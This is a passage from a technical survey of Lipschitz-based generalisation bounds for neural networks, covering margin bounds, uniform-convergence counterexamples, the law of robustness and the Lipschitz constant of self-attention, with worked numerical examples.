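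| 2 | 10,000 | 0.74 | 550,000 |
| 3 | 1 million | 7.4 | 55 million |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 74 million | 5 × 10²¹ |

A gap cannot exceed 1 here, so the bound is already vacuous with three inputs.

### Algorithmic robustness

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, count cells instead of functions. They call a learning algorithm (K, ε)-robust if one can divide the space of labelled inputs into K cells, without looking at the training data, such that the loss on any training example differs by at most ε from the loss on anything else in its cell. If no loss exceeds M, the gap is at most

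ε + M √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof compares each cell's share of the training data with its share of the population. These shares nearly agree when there are many more examples than cells, and within a cell the losses nearly agree by definition.

Smooth functions are robust in this sense because the loss changes little within a small enough cell. If every training input lies at least a distance γ from the classifier's decision boundary, cells narrower than γ give ε = 0, provided that examples with different labels go into different cells.

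The difficulty is the size of K. With M = 1, the bound falls below 100% only if K is less than about 0.72n, which is about 43,000 cells for the 60,000 training digits of MNIST. The crudest division splits the range of every input in half, and with ten labels it already produces 40,960 cells for 12 inputs. An MNIST digit has 784 inputs, which produce about 10²³⁶ cells before we count the labels.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, conclude that a Lipschitz bound alone is too weak to explain generalisation. The number of examples it requires can grow as (L/γ)ᵈ, where L is the bound, γ the margin and d the number of inputs. If L/γ is 10, that means 1,000 examples for three inputs and 10 billion for ten. Ulrike von Luxburg and Olivier Bousquet had found the same exponential growth in 2004 by analysing Lipschitz classifiers directly.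 Using the product of spectral norms as L raises the number further, because this product tends to grow exponentially with depth.

The low effective dimension of images helps, but not enough. Even if MNIST has only ten effective dimensions, dividing each into ten would still give 10 billion cells for 60,000 digits. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) reduces the dependence on the number of cells, K, by taking into account how the data are distributed among them. Its bound can be much smaller when the examples fall into a few cells. But if almost every example is the only one in its cell, most new inputs will land in cells that contain no training example. Finlay and colleagues prove that networks with a Lipschitz penalty generalise at a rate that does not depend on their depth, but this rate also gets worse as the number of input dimensions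 grows.

No proof could remove this problem without further assumptions. The earlier function made of narrow cones has a Lipschitz constant of only 10, yet it fits random labels and predicts nothing about new inputs. Any guarantee that depends only on the Lipschitz constant, the margin and the number of examples would also apply to that function. Similarly, Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz neural network to fit random labels almost perfectly.

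### The spectrally normalised margin bound

A linear classifier with slope 1 cannot form narrow cones, however many inputs it has. Knowing what kind of function produces the slope can therefore remove the exponential dependence on dimension. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, do this for networks with weight matrices W₁, …, Wₖ and activation functions such as ReLU. With high probability, the error rate on new data is at most

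(share of training examples with margin at most γ) + C × B × R / (γ√n),

plus a small term for bad luck in the sample. C stands for constants and logarithms, and B is the root mean square length of the training inputs. R is the spectral complexity,

R = ‖W₁‖ × … × ‖Wₖ‖ × ( Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ − Mᵢ‖ᵣ / ‖Wᵢ‖)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

The plain double bars denote spectral norms. The norm with the subscript r sums the Euclidean lengths of a matrix's rows, each of which holds the incoming weights of one unit. The user must choose the reference matrices Mᵢ before training. They can be zero, or the identity for a network whose layers make small corrections to their input.

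The product of spectral norms appears because the proof replaces every weight matrix with a nearby one from a finite list, and each later layer can multiply the resulting error by as much as its spectral norm. The sum measures how much freedom the layers have. It is zero if every layer's weight matrix equals its reference matrix, and large if the weights of many units have moved away from their reference values.

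Dividing by γ makes the bound independent of the scale of the scores. Multiplying the last layer by 10 multiplies both the product and every margin by 10, so with Mᵢ = 0 the bound stays the same. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows why a margin bound without the product would be false. Enlarging the weights could make all the margins enormous and push the bound towards zero without changing any predictions.

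A larger required margin γ reduces the complexity term, but more training examples then fall short of the margin and count as errors.

Bartlett and colleagues also prove a lower limit on these networks' Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels. For the class of all ReLU networks whose product of norms is at most r, this complexity grows at least in proportion to r. An analysis that limits only the product of norms therefore cannot avoid depending on it. The lower limit does not include the correction for the freedom of each layer, so that correction might be removable.

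### What the bound gives in practice

AlexNet makes a convenient test because Scaman and Virmaux calculated its product of spectral norms as 36 million. The network has eight layers of weights. With zero reference matrices, every ratio in the sum is at least 1, so the correction is at least 8^(3/2), or 22.6, and R is at least 810 million. If the pixel values are scaled to a mean square of 1, a 224 by 224 colour image has a length of 388. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images. Even with a generous margin of 10 and C = 1, the complexity term is

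388 × 810,000,000 / (10 × 1,131) ≈ 28 million.

The bound is therefore vacuous. Collecting more data would not help in practice, because the term shrinks only as 1/√n, and reducing it to 1 would take almost 10¹⁵ times as many images.

The looseness of the product is only part of the problem. In a network of ten orthogonal layers with 1,000 units each, the product is exactly 1. But with zero reference matrices, each ratio in the sum is 1,000, and the correction comes to about 31,600. For inputs of length 1, a margin of 1 and 50,000 examples, the complexity term is still 141. Reducing it to 1 would require a billion examples.

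A vacuous bound might still rank networks correctly, and Bartlett and colleagues used theirs mainly this way. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 without regularisation, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. The product of norms rose and fell with the gap between test and training error, except that it kept growing after the gap had levelled off. Dividing by the margin removed this growth. The margins, divided by the spectral complexity, were smaller for random labels than for correct ones and smaller for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST. Weight decay hardly changed them.

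Neyshabur and colleagues found similar results with another convolutional network. They also trained networks to fit 10,000 correctly labelled images together with varying numbers of randomly labelled ones. The more random labels a network had to memorise, the higher its test error and its norms. These are easy tests, since a network that memorises noise is very different from one that learns a pattern. The effect of changing the number of hidden units was harder to explain, because networks with more hidden units had lower test error on MNIST, but the spectral measure started to rise beyond 512 units.

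### Large comparisons of generalisation measures

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, ran the first large test. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, and varied seven settings:

- batch size, learning rate and optimiser;
- depth and width;
- weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

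They stopped each network at the same training loss and computed 40 measures that might predict its generalisation gap.

Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by comparing the networks in pairs. Kendall's rank correlation is the number of pairs that the measure ranks correctly minus the number it ranks incorrectly, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and about 0 for a random one. They calculated that a measure could score 0.36 in their experiment just by reflecting a network's depth, even if it was otherwise random. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results over the seven settings, which lowered this score to 0.11.

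The measure based on the product of spectral norms correlated strongly with generalisation, but in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts. Networks with higher values, which the theory treats as more complex, tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. Measures of sharpness, which record how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly, predicted generalisation best overall.

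*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected that such averages can hide both failures and successes. A measure might predict the effect of width almost perfectly and get the effect of depth backwards, yet still have a good average score. The paper argued that a good explanation should hold in every setting, and that researchers should judge a measure by whether its predictions still hold when conditions change.

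These results are stronger evidence against weight-based bounds than against smoothness as an explanation. The product of the layers' weight norms overestimates a network's true Lipschitz constant by a factor that varies with depth, so ranking networks by this product may reflect the size of the overestimate more than the steepness of the functions.

Later work has made the weakness of weight-based measures clearer. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on small images of clothing and computed its path norm, which combines the products of the weights along all routes from input to output. One version of this norm is also a Lipschitz bound. With the optimiser Adam, the norm was around 0.1 at a learning rate of 0.01, and between 100,000 and a million at a learning rate of 0.001. As the training set grew, the norm fell by four orders of magnitude at the lower rate but went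 up and down at the higher one. The test error hardly differed between the two learning rates.

Two training schedules can provably produce the same predictions at every step while the weights grow at very different rates. This happens in networks whose output does not depend on the scale of their weights, for example because a normalisation layer divides it out. A proper Lipschitz bound would include the normalisation layer, whose constant shrinks as the weights grow. Measures based only on the size of the weights omit this constant and can rise by orders of magnitude even though the function has not changed.

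### Nagarajan and Kolter's counterexample

In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter questioned the strategy behind these bounds. Covering arguments and the spectral bound both establish uniform convergence, which means that the error on the training sample is close to the error on new data for every function in some class at once. They first observed that such bounds can increase as the training set grows, even though the test error falls. They then constructed a problem in which uniform convergence must fail even if the class contains only the functions that training produces.

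In a numerical example, each input has one useful entry, equal to 0.2 times the class (1 or −1), and 100,000 entries of Gaussian noise whose squares sum to about 32. The classifier is linear, starts with zero weights and takes one training step on 100 examples, which sets its weights to the sum of the inputs multiplied by their classes. The useful entry then has a weight of 100 × 0.2 = 20. On any input, it contributes 20 × 0.2 = 4 to the score in favour of the correct class.

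The noise entries have weights too, because the sum includes the noise from all 100 training examples. On a new input, these weights are multiplied by fresh noise, and their contribution averages zero with a standard deviation of about 1, so the classifier errs on only about 0.004% of new inputs. On a training example, the weights include that example's own noise, which adds another 32 to the margin.

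If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the useful entry and the label, the contribution of 32 becomes −32 and the margin becomes about −28, so the classifier gets all 100 examples wrong. The altered training set was as likely to occur as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. This means that for almost every possible training set, training could have produced a classifier that is nearly perfect on new data but wrong on every example in that set. A uniform guarantee has to cover such pairs of classifier and training set, so its bound on the gap can't be below about 100%.

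The margin bound for linear classifiers fails here, as expected. The classifier has a slope of about 60, nearly all of it in the noise directions, and the inputs have a length B of about 5.7. With a margin γ of 33, which almost all training examples exceed, the term B × slope / (γ√n) is about 1 even without constants. The bound depends on the full slope, but new inputs practically never point in the direction where the slope is large.

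Nagarajan and Kolter trained a wide ReLU network to separate two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. It classified new points well, but it failed when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match.

Their result does not rule out every use of uniform convergence. Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy replied in 2020 that one can apply uniform convergence to a simpler classifier that behaves almost identically to the trained one on new data. In the example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier that is correct on both the original and the altered examples. A bound on its error and a bound on how often the two classifiers disagree together limit the trained classifier's error. Finding such a classifier for a real network is the hard part.

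Research has since moved towards other kinds of bound. PAC-Bayesian bounds apply to the average error of a random collection of networks, such as a trained network with noise added to its weights. Zhang and Louis list several non-vacuous ones, including one that Lotfi and colleagues obtained in 2022 by compressing networks. They favour a bound that depends on the probability that random weights fit the training data. This bound reflected the differences in difficulty between MNIST, clothing images and CIFAR-10, which a well-regarded PAC-Bayesian measure did not. However, it doesn't depend on the training algorithm, so it can't explain why one algorithm generalises better than another.

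### Slope measured near the data

Measuring a network's slope directly avoids the looseness of weight-based bounds. In 2018, Roman Novak, Yasaman Bahri and colleagues trained thousands of fully connected networks on four sets of images. They averaged the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities over test inputs. Networks with smaller averages tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, was associated with flatter functions and better generalisation. Random labels and training on the full data set at each step were associated with the opposite.

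Part of this correlation may come from confidence, because the derivatives of the probabilities shrink as a network becomes more confident. A network that is unsure about many test images will therefore have a high average slope and will probably also make more mistakes. Separately, Jiang and colleagues objected that the study looked only at correlations for a few measures.

In 2022, Benoit Dherin, Michael Munn and colleagues avoided the problem of confidence by applying the Tikhonov penalty from earlier sections to the logits, a measure they called geometric complexity. They found that weight decay, spectral norm penalties, noise and several other common training techniques all reduce it. This makes low average slope a plausible common factor in methods that help generalisation, but these methods could instead help for separate reasons and flatten the function as a side effect.

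### Double descent

As a network grows, its test error often falls, rises to a peak when the network is just large enough to fit the training data, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent, and the slope of the network's output follows it too. Grigory Khromov and Sidak Pal Singh, in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found double descent in both upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant as they widened their networks. Matteo Gamba, Hossein Azizpour and Mårten Björkman found in 2023 that slopes estimated from the data closely track test error as it rises and falls. Dherin and colleagues report the same for geometric complexity.

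Linear regression shows why smoothness and generalisation can improve together. Suppose we have 100 training examples with independent, standard normal features, and the outcomes are pure noise with variance 1. With fewer than 100 features we use least squares, and with more we choose the smallest coefficients that fit the data exactly. With p features, the average squared slope is then p/(99 − p) below the peak near p = 100 and 100/(p − 101) above it.

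| Features | Typical slope | Mean squared error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 90 | 3.2 | 11.0 |
| 110 | 3.3 | 12.1 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

With about 100 features, the model can only just fit the noise, and only with large coefficients. With many more features, it can fit the same noise using many small coefficients.

Slope and error match perfectly in this example because the best prediction is zero everywhere, so any slope is an error. If the true slope for one feature were 2, a fitted slope of 1 would be as bad as a fitted slope of 3. Double descent therefore supports the view that networks near the peak are too steep, but it doesn't show that flatter networks are always better.

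### Does making a network smoother improve it?

A training setting might affect slope and generalisation separately, making them correlated even if slope had no influence on generalisation. Researchers can test for this by changing the smoothness and measuring the test error, but Jiang and colleagues warn that even this is hard to interpret. A smoothness penalty may make the training loss harder to minimise, so that a high test error reflects poor training. Ordinary training is also biased towards certain functions, and nobody can switch this bias off. A penalty that duplicates the bias could leave the test error unchanged even if smoothness matters.

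The experiments in earlier sections that penalised the Jacobian gave mixed results. The penalty clearly reduced the error of Rifai and colleagues' network on MNIST, but Hoffman and colleagues cut the Jacobian norm about thirtyfold on two data sets without improving accuracy on either. If slope at the data were the main cause of good generalisation, a reduction of this size should have improved accuracy substantially.

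In 2026 experiments, Chiron and colleagues varied the Lipschitz limit while keeping the loss the same, and clean accuracy fell at each step as they tightened the limit from 128 to 1. This is strong evidence that tighter limits do not improve accuracy in that range. It is weaker evidence about the generalisation gap, because a tight limit also prevents the network from fitting its training data. For example, a constant function has no generalisation gap, but it is wrong 90% of the time on ten equally common classes.

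Smoothness seems to help most when a network would otherwise fit noise. In a small synthetic example, Finlay and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the points, and the function they obtained with a Lipschitz penalty corrected those labels. The gain is similar to that of ridge regression, whose penalty reduces errors due to noise but adds bias. On large image sets with mostly correct labels, the bias can easily add more error than the penalty removes.

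A cleaner experiment would vary the slope between training images while holding the training loss, the margins and the architecture fixed. This is possible in principle because two functions can agree around every training example and differ greatly elsewhere, as the flat-topped cones show. In practice, the available penalties and Lipschitz limits change the fit, the confidence and the slope together.

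## Why might a smooth fit need a very large model?

A small network that fits noisy training data exactly has to be steep. Bubeck and Sellke proved a precise version of this claim in 2021 and called it the universal law of robustness. Suppose a model has p adjustable weights and learns from n examples with d inputs each. If it fits the examples more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order

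√(nd/p).

As a rule of thumb, solving n equations takes n unknowns, so about n weights should be enough to fit n labels. With p = n, however, the formula gives a Lipschitz constant of √d, so the fit is steep. Lowering the constant to about 1 takes nd weights, d times as many. For 10,000 examples with 100 inputs each, the formula gives a constant of 10 with 10,000 weights and a constant of 1 with a million.

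The full statement assumes inputs of length about 1 and labels between −1 and 1. Let σ² be the noise level, meaning the average variance of the labels that one and the same input can receive. The best possible prediction, the conditional mean, has a mean squared error of σ². If a model's training error is at most σ² − ε, then, up to constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant is at least

(ε/σ) √(nd/p).

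With high probability, this holds simultaneously for every function the model can represent, so no training algorithm can avoid it.

### Isoperimetry

The law assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a moderate Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over nearly all of the data.

For example, spread points evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and let the function return a point's first coordinate. Its Lipschitz constant is 1. The squared coordinates of each point sum to 1, so a typical coordinate has size 1/√d. That is 0.58 in three dimensions but only 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions, where fewer than one point in a million has a first coordinate beyond 0.05 in either direction. Isoperimetry means that every function with Lipschitz constant L behaves in this way. The probability that it differs from its mean by t or more is at most

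2 exp(−dt² / (2cL²)),

where c is a constant that depends on the distribution of the inputs. Suitably scaled Gaussian noise, spheres and cubes all satisfy this condition. So do some curved surfaces inside a larger space, and for these the dimension of the surface replaces d.

Real data tend to form clusters, and a smooth function that separates pictures of cats from pictures of lorries is not nearly constant. Bubeck and Sellke therefore allow a mixture of clusters that each satisfy isoperimetry, provided there are far fewer clusters than examples. Because of its constants, this condition would allow only three clusters for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images at ε = 0.5 and 99% confidence, although the images belong to 1,000 classes.

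### Counting the smooth functions

The proof starts with a single function, chosen before anyone has seen the data. Suppose the labels are random, with 1 and −1 equally likely, and the function's mean is zero or positive. To fit a label of −1, the function has to be at least 1 below its mean, and isoperimetry makes this very unlikely. To fit all the data, it has to do so at about half of the training inputs. (If the mean is negative, the same argument applies to the labels of 1.)

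Suppose there are 10,000 examples with 100 inputs each, and c = 1. A function with L = 1 fits one label of −1 with probability at most 2e⁻⁵⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻²², and it must do so for about 5,000 independent examples. A single smooth function therefore has practically no chance, but a network can represent many functions. If each weight can take 1,000 values, p weights give at most 10³ᵖ functions. The chance that at least one of them fits is at most the number of functions times the chance for a single function, so a fit is unlikely unless p is large enough.

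| Lipschitz constant | Highest chance that one function fits | Fewest weights needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^(−107,000) | 36,000 |
| 2 | 10^(−25,600) | 8,500 |
| 3 | 10^(−10,600) | 3,500 |

The number of weights is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the Lipschitz constant, as in the formula. It is much lower than nd, which is a million here, because the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. Bubeck and Sellke's general theorem is looser still, and with its explicit constants it requires only about 14 weights for the same example with L = 1. The law therefore describes how the required size grows with n and d, but it cannot be used to calculate the size for a particular data set.

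The general theorem also covers partly random labels and approximate fits. Each label is its conditional mean plus a noise term zᵢ. Expanding the squared error shows that a model's error can be ε below the noise level only if its outputs correlate with the noise, with the average of f(xᵢ)zᵢ at least about ε/4. If f is nearly constant, the noise terms cancel in this average. The rest of the proof uses the same function-counting argument as before.

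About nd weights are enough for a smooth fit, so the law is tight up to constant and logarithmic factors. One such fit places a smooth bump on every training input, like the cones that fitted random labels in an earlier example. Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are about 1.41 apart, so the bumps can be wide and the slope stays moderate. The function has to store the n inputs and their labels, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, or 1.01 million in the example. Storing only 25 of the 100 dimensions reduces this to 260,000 numbers but roughly doubles the slope.

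### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to two image collections in a discussion they call highly speculative. They guessed the effective dimension of the images and used that as d.

For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, they assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which puts nd, the predicted number of weights, at roughly 1 to 10 million. They compared this with experiments by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who trained networks of different sizes to resist attacks. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at around 3 million. The prediction is closer to these results than the old counting rule, which suggests tens of thousands of weights. The match is still weak evidence for the law, because a tenfold range for the dimension makes agreement easy. The experiments also measured accuracy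 on new images under attacks that limit the change to each pixel, whereas the law concerns training error and Euclidean distance.

Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a smooth fit to ImageNet would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ weights. They took 14 million images with 200,000 inputs each and assumed an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of inputs. Robustly trained ImageNet networks had 10⁸ to 10⁹ weights at the time, so Bubeck and Sellke raised the possibility that robust models did not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

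This conclusion depends heavily on the guesses.

| Images | Effective dimension | nd |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 2,000 | 28 billion |
| 14 million | 40 | 560 million |
| 1.28 million | 2,000 | 2.6 billion |
| 1.28 million | 40 | 51 million |

The dimension of 40 is the published estimate mentioned earlier. Bubeck and Sellke point out that it may be too low for this purpose, because a sphere of radius r behaves as if its dimension were d/r². The smaller number of images is the size of the training set for most ImageNet networks. For the case in the bottom row, the networks of 2021 were already large enough.

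### Noise, early stopping and the size of the weights

The law does not hold without label noise. For example, if every label equals the first input coordinate, a linear function with one nonzero weight fits any number of examples with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

When the labels contain only a little noise, a smooth fit needs fewer than nd weights. A perfect fit has ε = σ², so the formula becomes σ√(nd/p), and a Lipschitz constant of 1 requires σ²nd weights. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in widely used data sets are wrong. If the labels are 1 or −1 and 3.3% of them are flipped at random, σ² is 0.13, so the fit needs 0.13nd weights. Bubeck and Sellke's estimates for MNIST and ImageNet leave out this factor.

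The law also does not apply if training ends before the error drops below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke suggest early stopping to get a smooth model without a huge number of weights. They note that Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter found in 2020 that early stopping helps in adversarial training.

Another assumption is that the weights are not astronomically large. Otherwise a single weight could encode a whole data set in its digits. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with one adjustable number that can fit at least three quarters of a set of random labels, with a Lipschitz constant of order d^(3/2). The number may have to be as large as 2 to the power 2ᵈ, which is about 10³⁰⁸ for d = 10. Real networks cannot do this because computers store each weight in a limited number of bits. With 32 bits per weight, p weights can represent at most 2^(32p) functions, however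 many layers the network has, so the counting argument applies directly.

The law also applies to a large network that has been compressed. Bubeck and Sellke show that if at most s weights are nonzero, s replaces p in the formula, apart from a factor that grows with the logarithm of the original size.

### Data without isoperimetry

Wu and colleagues drop isoperimetry and assume only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. A function with Lipschitz constant L can then vary by at most 2L, so its values are still somewhat concentrated around their mean, but no longer more so in higher dimensions. The factor d disappears, and the lower limit becomes

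ε √(n/p),

again up to constants and logarithms. It allows a smooth fit with about n weights instead of nd.

Wu and colleagues conclude that moderate size may be enough for general data, and mention that networks with 10⁷ to 10⁸ weights can fit ImageNet robustly. However, their weaker limit does not show that smaller networks suffice. It holds for more kinds of data, but the stronger limit still applies where isoperimetry holds. They also call their limit tight, citing earlier work on two-layer networks by Bubeck, Yuanzhi Li and Dheeraj Nagaraj, which counts neurons rather than weights. A neuron with d inputs has about d weights, so k neurons have about kd weights in total. Writing p for that total, √(n/k) is about the same as √(nd/p).

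Their second result holds for a model of any size. A function that fits below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d), because the training inputs get closer together as their number grows. In practice this bound is very weak. With ten dimensions, the largest possible ε and the constants in the result, it rules out a Lipschitz constant of 1 only when there are more than 10²⁹ examples.

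Wu and colleagues' theorem does not support their suggestion that practitioners with too much data for its dimension might remove examples or pad the inputs with extra features. Removing examples lowers the limit for models that memorise noise, but it does not make any particular model smoother. Wu and colleagues also prove that for some distributions, a learner restricted to smooth functions needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with d.

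### Classifiers

Bubeck and Sellke proved the main theorem for squared error and sketched an extension to other losses. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extends the argument to all Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes squared error and cross-entropy and for which the conditional mean is the best prediction. Here the noise level is the expected loss of the conditional mean. The law keeps its form, but the lower limit is divided by the number of outputs, so it is ten times weaker for a classifier with ten classes. For cross-entropy, the result also requires every class to have at least some minimum probability for every input. Clear images break this condition, because hardly anyone would label a clearly written 1 as an 8.

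Because a classifier's Lipschitz constant depends on the scale of its scores, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, use the average distance from an input to the decision boundary instead, which they call class stability. Suppose a classifier's error rate on the training data is lower, by a fixed amount, than the error rate that the best classifier of its kind achieves on new data. Its class stability is then at most of order

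√(p/(nd)),

or of order 1/√d if that is larger. With p = n, the average distance to the boundary is therefore at most about 1/√d, and a distance of order 1 takes about nd weights. The theorem covers networks with abrupt activation functions, which have no finite Lipschitz constant. In its simplest form it applies to a finite list of classifiers, with p standing for the logarithm of the list's length. For networks with continuously adjustable weights, von Berg and colleagues limit the average margin divided by the Lipschitz constant of the scores, which is closely related to the certified radius.

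### Robust test error

The law concerns the training data, but users care about accuracy on new data under attack. Bubeck and Sellke called the relationship between the two a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) takes a step towards connecting them for squared error.

If an attacker can move each input by at most ρ, the output of a function with Lipschitz constant L changes by at most Lρ. The training error under attack is therefore at most

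(√(training error) + Lρ)².

On new data, the error under attack cannot be lower than the noise level. Suppose the noise level is 0.25, the training error is 0.04, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1. The training error under attack is at most (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09, while the error on new data is at least 0.25. A smooth model that has memorised noisy labels therefore looks robust on its training data, but this does not carry over to new data.

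More and colleagues also derive lower bounds on L from this gap. They report that the order stays n^(1/d) for all smooth functions, but depends on ρ for only those with a small error under attack. The difference seems to come from the method of proof. The terms with ρ enter through the inequality above, which both versions use. The functions in the second version also fit the clean data below the noise level, so Wu and colleagues' lower bound still applies to them. Neither version involves the number of weights, and the paper contains no experiments.

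### Size does not produce smoothness

The law gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for a smooth fit. A model with far fewer than nd weights cannot fit pure noise smoothly, but a model with more weights can still be steep. With its extra weights set to zero, a large network can represent every function that a smaller one can, so it can be just as steep.

Whether training finds a smooth function depends on the kind of model. According to von Berg and colleagues, Simone Bombari and colleagues proved in 2023 that very wide networks whose weights hardly move during training fit the data smoothly if they have enough weights. They also proved that this is not true of random features models, in which training changes only the last layer and the earlier weights stay random.

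Von Berg and colleagues tested the effect of size by training networks with four or eight hidden layers and 128 to 2,048 units per layer. All the networks they compared classified at least 99% of their training images correctly. On CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances to the decision boundary, and these distances levelled off much as test accuracy did. The result agrees with the law, but the experiment does not isolate its mechanism. The training labels had no added noise, test accuracy was only around 50%, and an attack that misses the nearest boundary overestimates the distance. LipNeXt's gains from scale on ImageNet fit the law and other explanations equally well.

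### Language models

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. The next token is often uncertain even for a perfect predictor, so the noise level is high. The law constrains a model only if its training loss falls below this level, and a single pass over the data makes that unlikely.

Suppose a text contains the results of fair coin tosses. The best prediction for each toss is 50% heads, which gives a cross-entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that sees each toss only once has to predict it before seeing the result, so its expected average loss on the tosses is at least 0.69. It could get lower only by memorising the results and then seeing the same tosses again. Ordinary text also has a noise level, and no model's expected loss can fall below it during a single pass, because the training loss is then measured on new data.

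The sizes of models and data sets support the same conclusion. Chinchilla, a language model DeepMind described in 2022, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per weight. Even the old counting rule of one weight per token would require 1.4 trillion weights for an exact fit. Von Berg and colleagues nevertheless say that current language models are well within the regime where training loss can approach zero, and suggest that their theorem may help explain why such models generalise. Das and colleagues are more cautious, noting in a footnote that current language models may not have far more weights than examples, as is usually assumed. Their caution is better founded for models trained in about one pass over the data.

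Models can still memorise passages that occur many times in the training data. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller data set, may also involve several passes and can push the loss below the noise level. The law would then apply in principle, but its size requirement would be small. With 10,000 examples and an effective dimension of 1,000, nd is 10 million, far below the size of most language models. The version for cross-entropy is weaker still, because it divides the limit by the number of possible tokens, often 100,000 or more.

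## Why do Lipschitz bounds become uninformative for transformers?

A transformer repeatedly mixes information between the vectors in a sequence, using an operation called self-attention. Each vector represents a token, which can be a piece of text or a small patch of an image. Self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. Restricting the inputs makes the constant finite, but the layers' bounds still multiply, and their product reaches 10²⁶⁴ for one fairly small language model.

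### Self-attention

A self-attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The score of token j for token i is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by √k, where k is the number of entries in each query and key. The softmax function converts token i's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output at position i is the weighted average of all the values. Most transformers run several of these operations, called heads, in parallel and combine their results.

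With single numbers as tokens and all three matrices equal to 1, the output at the first position is

f₁ = Σⱼ pⱼxⱼ, where pⱼ is proportional to exp(x₁xⱼ).

Let the tokens be 0, R and −R. Every score for the first token is zero, so each weight is 1/3 and the output is 0. If the first token moves to a small number h, the weight on R rises to about (1 + hR)/3 and the weight on −R falls to about (1 − hR)/3. The output becomes approximately (h + 2R²h)/3, so its derivative with respect to the first token is

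1/3 + 2R²/3.

| R | Derivative | Output after the first token moves from 0 to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 67 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 57.5 |

The derivative grows without limit as R grows, so no Lipschitz constant exists. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves this for token vectors of any dimension and for every p-norm, provided none of the learned matrices is zero. The derivative contains the variance of the tokens under the attention weights, which is 2R²/3 in the example. The further apart the other tokens are, the faster the weights shift towards one of them when the first token moves. Adding intercepts to the queries and keys does not bound the derivative.

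The softmax function itself is very smooth. For two equal scores, its Jacobian has rows (1/4, −1/4) and (−1/4, 1/4), with a spectral norm of 1/2. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that 1/2 is the exact Lipschitz constant in the same family of norms. Many earlier papers assumed a constant of 1, and one reported 1/4. Attention is steep because it multiplies tokens by one another to compute the scores before the softmax, then multiplies the resulting weights by the tokens again.

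Kim and colleagues propose L2 attention, which bases the score on the negative squared distance between query and key. In the example, the distant tokens R and −R receive almost no weight, and the derivative stays below 1.7 for every R. L2 attention is Lipschitz only if queries and keys use the same matrix. Even then, the bound on its Euclidean Lipschitz constant grows with the number of tokens n, roughly as √n × log n.

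### Normalisation

Ordinary transformers avoid extremely large inputs to attention by normalising each token first. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both then apply a learned scaling to each entry. Before that scaling, every token of 768 entries has length √768, or about 27.7.

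Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, point out that the inputs to attention lie in a ball whose radius R depends only on the normalisation layer's learned parameters. Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on such a ball. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that restricting inputs to a bounded set is harmless in practice, because a model's input space is finite. This guarantees a finite Lipschitz constant, but it may still be enormous.

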